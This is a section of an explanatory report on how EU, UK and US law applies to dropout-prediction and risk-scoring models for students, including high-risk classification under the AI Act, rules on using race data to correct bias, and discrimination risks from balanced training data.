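There is therefore fairly good evidence that early warning systems can rank students, but weak evidence that the ranking leads to better outcomes. A large state could improve the evidence on outcomes with a randomized trial. If Wisconsin offered tutoring at random to half of 2,000 pupils near its cut-off, of whom about 80% would otherwise graduate on time, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-percentage-point improvement. DEWS labelled some 7,000 pupils in each grade as high-risk every year,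 so one cohort would have provided enough pupils, although the state would have had to wait four years for the results.

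## What the law requires of automated decisions about students

A college that uses a risk score to offer tutoring has far fewer legal duties than one that uses the same score to reject applicants. None of the main laws in the European Union, Britain or the United States mentions balancing training data or sets an acceptable gap between groups. The main legal risk of balancing is that a college can hold students of different races to different thresholds without anyone deciding to.

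### Which student models the EU treats as high-risk

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. Point 3 of Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions and courses, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this list to examples. None of the examples is a dropout model, but several are similar enough to suggest how the Commission would treat one.

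| What the prediction is for | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Rejecting applicants who seem likely to drop out | High-risk, as admission |
| Deciding who is eligible for a scholarship | High-risk, as admission |
| Setting final grades, as England did in 2020 | High-risk, as evaluation of learning outcomes |
| Placing pupils in basic or advanced maths | High-risk, as assessment of level |
| Showing teachers who is falling behind, so that they can offer help | Outside the list |

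The European Commission's high-risk category excludes learning analytics platforms that track students' progress and inform teachers, because they generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. Wisconsin's colour-coded lists were much like these platforms. It is less clear whether a flag with automatic consequences would be high-risk. The category includes tools that place students with special needs in programmes and recommend how much support they get, so a flag that moved students into a compulsory remedial course might count too.

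The Act exempts some systems within the four uses, such as those that only prepare files for a human decision. The exemption never applies to profiling, which includes predicting a person's academic path from their data, so it doesn't cover a model that scores individual students. Letting staff overrule the score doesn't exempt a system either, since the Commission treats course-placement tools as high-risk even though teachers make the final decision.

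The guidelines are not binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, largely because the technical standards were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still in development. Developers who follow such standards are legally presumed to comply, but for now they have little official guidance on how to test for bias.

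A system already in use on that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which will matter to many state schools and universities. Retraining the same model on a new year's students seems unlikely to count as a significant design change. Starting to balance the data by race might count, because it can change which students the model flags.

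### Can balanced data be representative?

Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the setting of that use. The last requirement is a problem for a college that buys a model trained on another country's distance learners.

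On a literal reading, a training set in which half the students fail does not represent a college where a tenth do. Some of the students SMOTE invents may also have the wrong outcome, which would count as an error. Copying doesn't make a small group better represented in any useful sense. When Cheng and colleagues copied 25 students' records until there were 190, those records still described only 25 students.

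There are also good arguments that the Act allows artificially balanced training data. It requires data that suit the purpose, and a model may need more examples of a rare outcome than a sample with the natural mix of outcomes provides. Datasets can meet the requirements in combination, so a developer could pair a balanced training set with validation data that keep the natural mix. Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*. Changing the training data is an obvious measure to try.

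The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has ruled on how it affects balancing. The more plausible reading is that developers may balance training data if they can explain why, document it and correct the scores afterwards. Balanced test data are much harder to defend, because the Act defines testing data as data used to confirm how a system will perform before it goes into use, and a balanced test set exaggerates a model's precision.

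*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* notes that neither the Act nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) specifies how to measure bias, which leaves the choice to developers, standards bodies and discrimination law. A developer could therefore report only the measures on which a model treats groups equally. Developers should choose the measure based on what happens when a student is flagged, and record the choice before they see the results.

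### Using race or health data to correct bias

Balancing by race requires knowing students' race. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex, age or family income. A college therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to balance by sex, but usually needs an additional justification to balance by ethnicity or disability.

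The 2026 regulation moved the relevant permission into a new Article 4a. It lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, which replace names with codes.
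- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer's records explain why the data were necessary.

Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, if bias could do serious harm such as unlawful discrimination. It permits these organisations to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. A college whose tutoring list falls outside Annex III could use it. The European Union justifies the extension by calling bias correction a substantial public interest. Its data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the strict necessity test to stay, according to the National Law Review, and it did.

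The first condition is easier to meet for detecting bias than for correcting it. A college has to know which of its real students are disabled to find out whether its model misses them. But if it wants to balance its training data by disability, it has to explain why other data would not work. Cock and colleagues narrowed gaps by balancing students' patterns of behaviour, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether the college had tried that.

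The deletion rule oddly favours balancing, which hides the use of different thresholds, over openly applying a separate threshold to each group. Balancing uses race only while the model is being trained, after which the developer can delete the data. Openly applying separate thresholds requires the race of every new student for as long as the system runs, which is hard to describe as temporary correction. The ban on passing data to others may also cause problems where a college holds the records and a company trains the model.

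### Explaining an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A college may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the student gives explicit consent, and the college must usually offer human review. Further limits apply if the decision relies on special-category data. The article would normally cover an automatic rejection but probably not an offer of optional tutoring.

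Having a staff member approve every result may not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores applicants for a university whose admissions office nearly always follows the score.

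People subject to these decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court explained what this requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* summarizes the ruling as requiring an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, one good enough for the person to contest the decision. Handing over a complicated formula isn't sufficient. The Court suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

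This would be awkward for a college using an uncorrected balanced model. Suppose the model gives an applicant with a true dropout risk of 20% a score of 69%, and the college rejects them. Telling the applicant they have a 69% chance of dropping out would be wrong. If the model uses race, explaining how different data about the applicant would have changed the result could be worse, because it might show that the same applicant in another racial group would have scored 37% and been admitted.

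### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22, replacing it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on special-category data such as ethnicity, which generally need explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest.

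The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. This permission does not cover processing done to make decisions about particular individuals. A university can therefore rely on it to compare a model's recall between ethnic groups, but not to set an applicant's threshold according to ethnicity.

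Discrimination law also applies whether or not a decision is automated. Under the Equality Act 2010, universities and schools in Great Britain may not treat a student less favourably because of race. A rule that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

Public bodies, including state schools and most universities, must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The police had not established whether the software was biased. A university that buys a dropout model without testing it on its own students could breach the duty in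 the same way, and a supplier's refusal to share its training data would probably not excuse the university.

### The United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which covers nearly all colleges and public schools. The courts read it as banning only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies also issued regulations against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than others. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the government.

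The federal government has since withdrawn from much of its disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department has had separate regulations with similar wording, and a college should check their current status. If a model wrongly rejects Black students more often than White students, a Black student it wrongly rejects now has little prospect of federal help when the gap in error rates is the only evidence. A student who can show that a college deliberately used race against them can still sue.

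The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) controls who may see identifiable student records, but it sets no standard for a model's accuracy or fairness. Colleges may share these records without consent with contractors under their direct control, and with organizations that conduct studies for them to develop, validate or administer predictive tests. Students can inspect their records, which may include a stored risk score, and ask the college to correct misleading ones. They have been unable to sue under FERPA since *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002).

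Colorado came closest to adopting broader rules. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to guard against algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law, SB 26-189, that replaced the Act before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

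Colorado's law still requires transparency and documentation, and gives rights to the people affected, when an automated tool materially influences a "consequential decision". Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) reports that education is among the areas covered. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Rejecting an applicant would presumably count as a consequential decision, but offering someone a tutor may not.

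### One college with two hidden thresholds

Suppose a college balances the outcomes within each racial group and, as in the earlier example, the resulting model flags students above a true risk of 10% in group A and 30% in group B. If a student in each group has a 20% risk, the model flags only the one in A. That student has reason to complain if the college rejects flagged students, while the student in B has reason to complain if it offers them tutoring.

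In the EU, Directive 2000/43/EC bans racial discrimination in education. If a college's model treats two students in the same position differently because of race, that is direct discrimination, whether or not the college intended it. The college can defend it only under an exception written into the law. If race is not an input but the model infers it from neighbourhood or previous school, this is more likely to be indirect discrimination, which the college can try to justify. A statistical gap between racial groups can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the college.

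The AI Act tells developers of high-risk systems to mitigate bias, and Article 4a lets them process data on race to do it, but the article does not permit unequal treatment of the students concerned. That limit would weaken a defence the college based on the Act. The college would have a better case if it acted under a national scheme, because the directive lets member states adopt measures to compensate for racial disadvantage. Even then, it would have to explain why it needed this method when it could train on the original data and apply one threshold to everybody.

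British law leads to a similar conclusion. A college cannot justify direct race discrimination with a good reason, but the Equality Act allows "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help a group that is disadvantaged or under-represented. Extra tutoring for a group with a high failure rate might qualify. The balanced model does the opposite, because group B fails more often but its students must show stronger signs of risk before they are offered help. In admissions the model would favour group B, but a lower entry standard for one ethnic group is harder to defend than outreach or preparatory courses. The Act does, however, allow institutions to treat disabled people more favourably than others.

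The risk is greatest in the United States. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race. That ban doesn't apply to colleges, but balancing within racial groups can do almost exactly what it prohibits. Title VI covers tutoring as well as admission, so a student in B who missed out on help could bring a claim.

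In the United States, a college's best defence is that it used race only to build the model and never to judge an individual. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's new admissions rules, which did not use applicants' race, although the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But those rules were the same for everyone. A college has no such defence if its model takes race as an input, or reconstructs it from other inputs, and the model's effective threshold depends on race. Gittlin recommends group-specific thresholds on the evidence of their performance, but acknowledges that equal-treatment rules may limit what developers can do.

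The case for treating groups differently is stronger when a model's scores are wrong in different ways for each group. Wisconsin's scores had this fault, and correcting them separately for each group would have treated pupils at equal risk alike. European and British courts might well accept that as equal treatment, especially if a college could show the calibration data. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider COMPAS scores that took a defendant's sex into account, partly because this made them more accurate. American courts examine the use of race much more strictly, so an American college would be safer looking for better inputs that remove the error for everyone.
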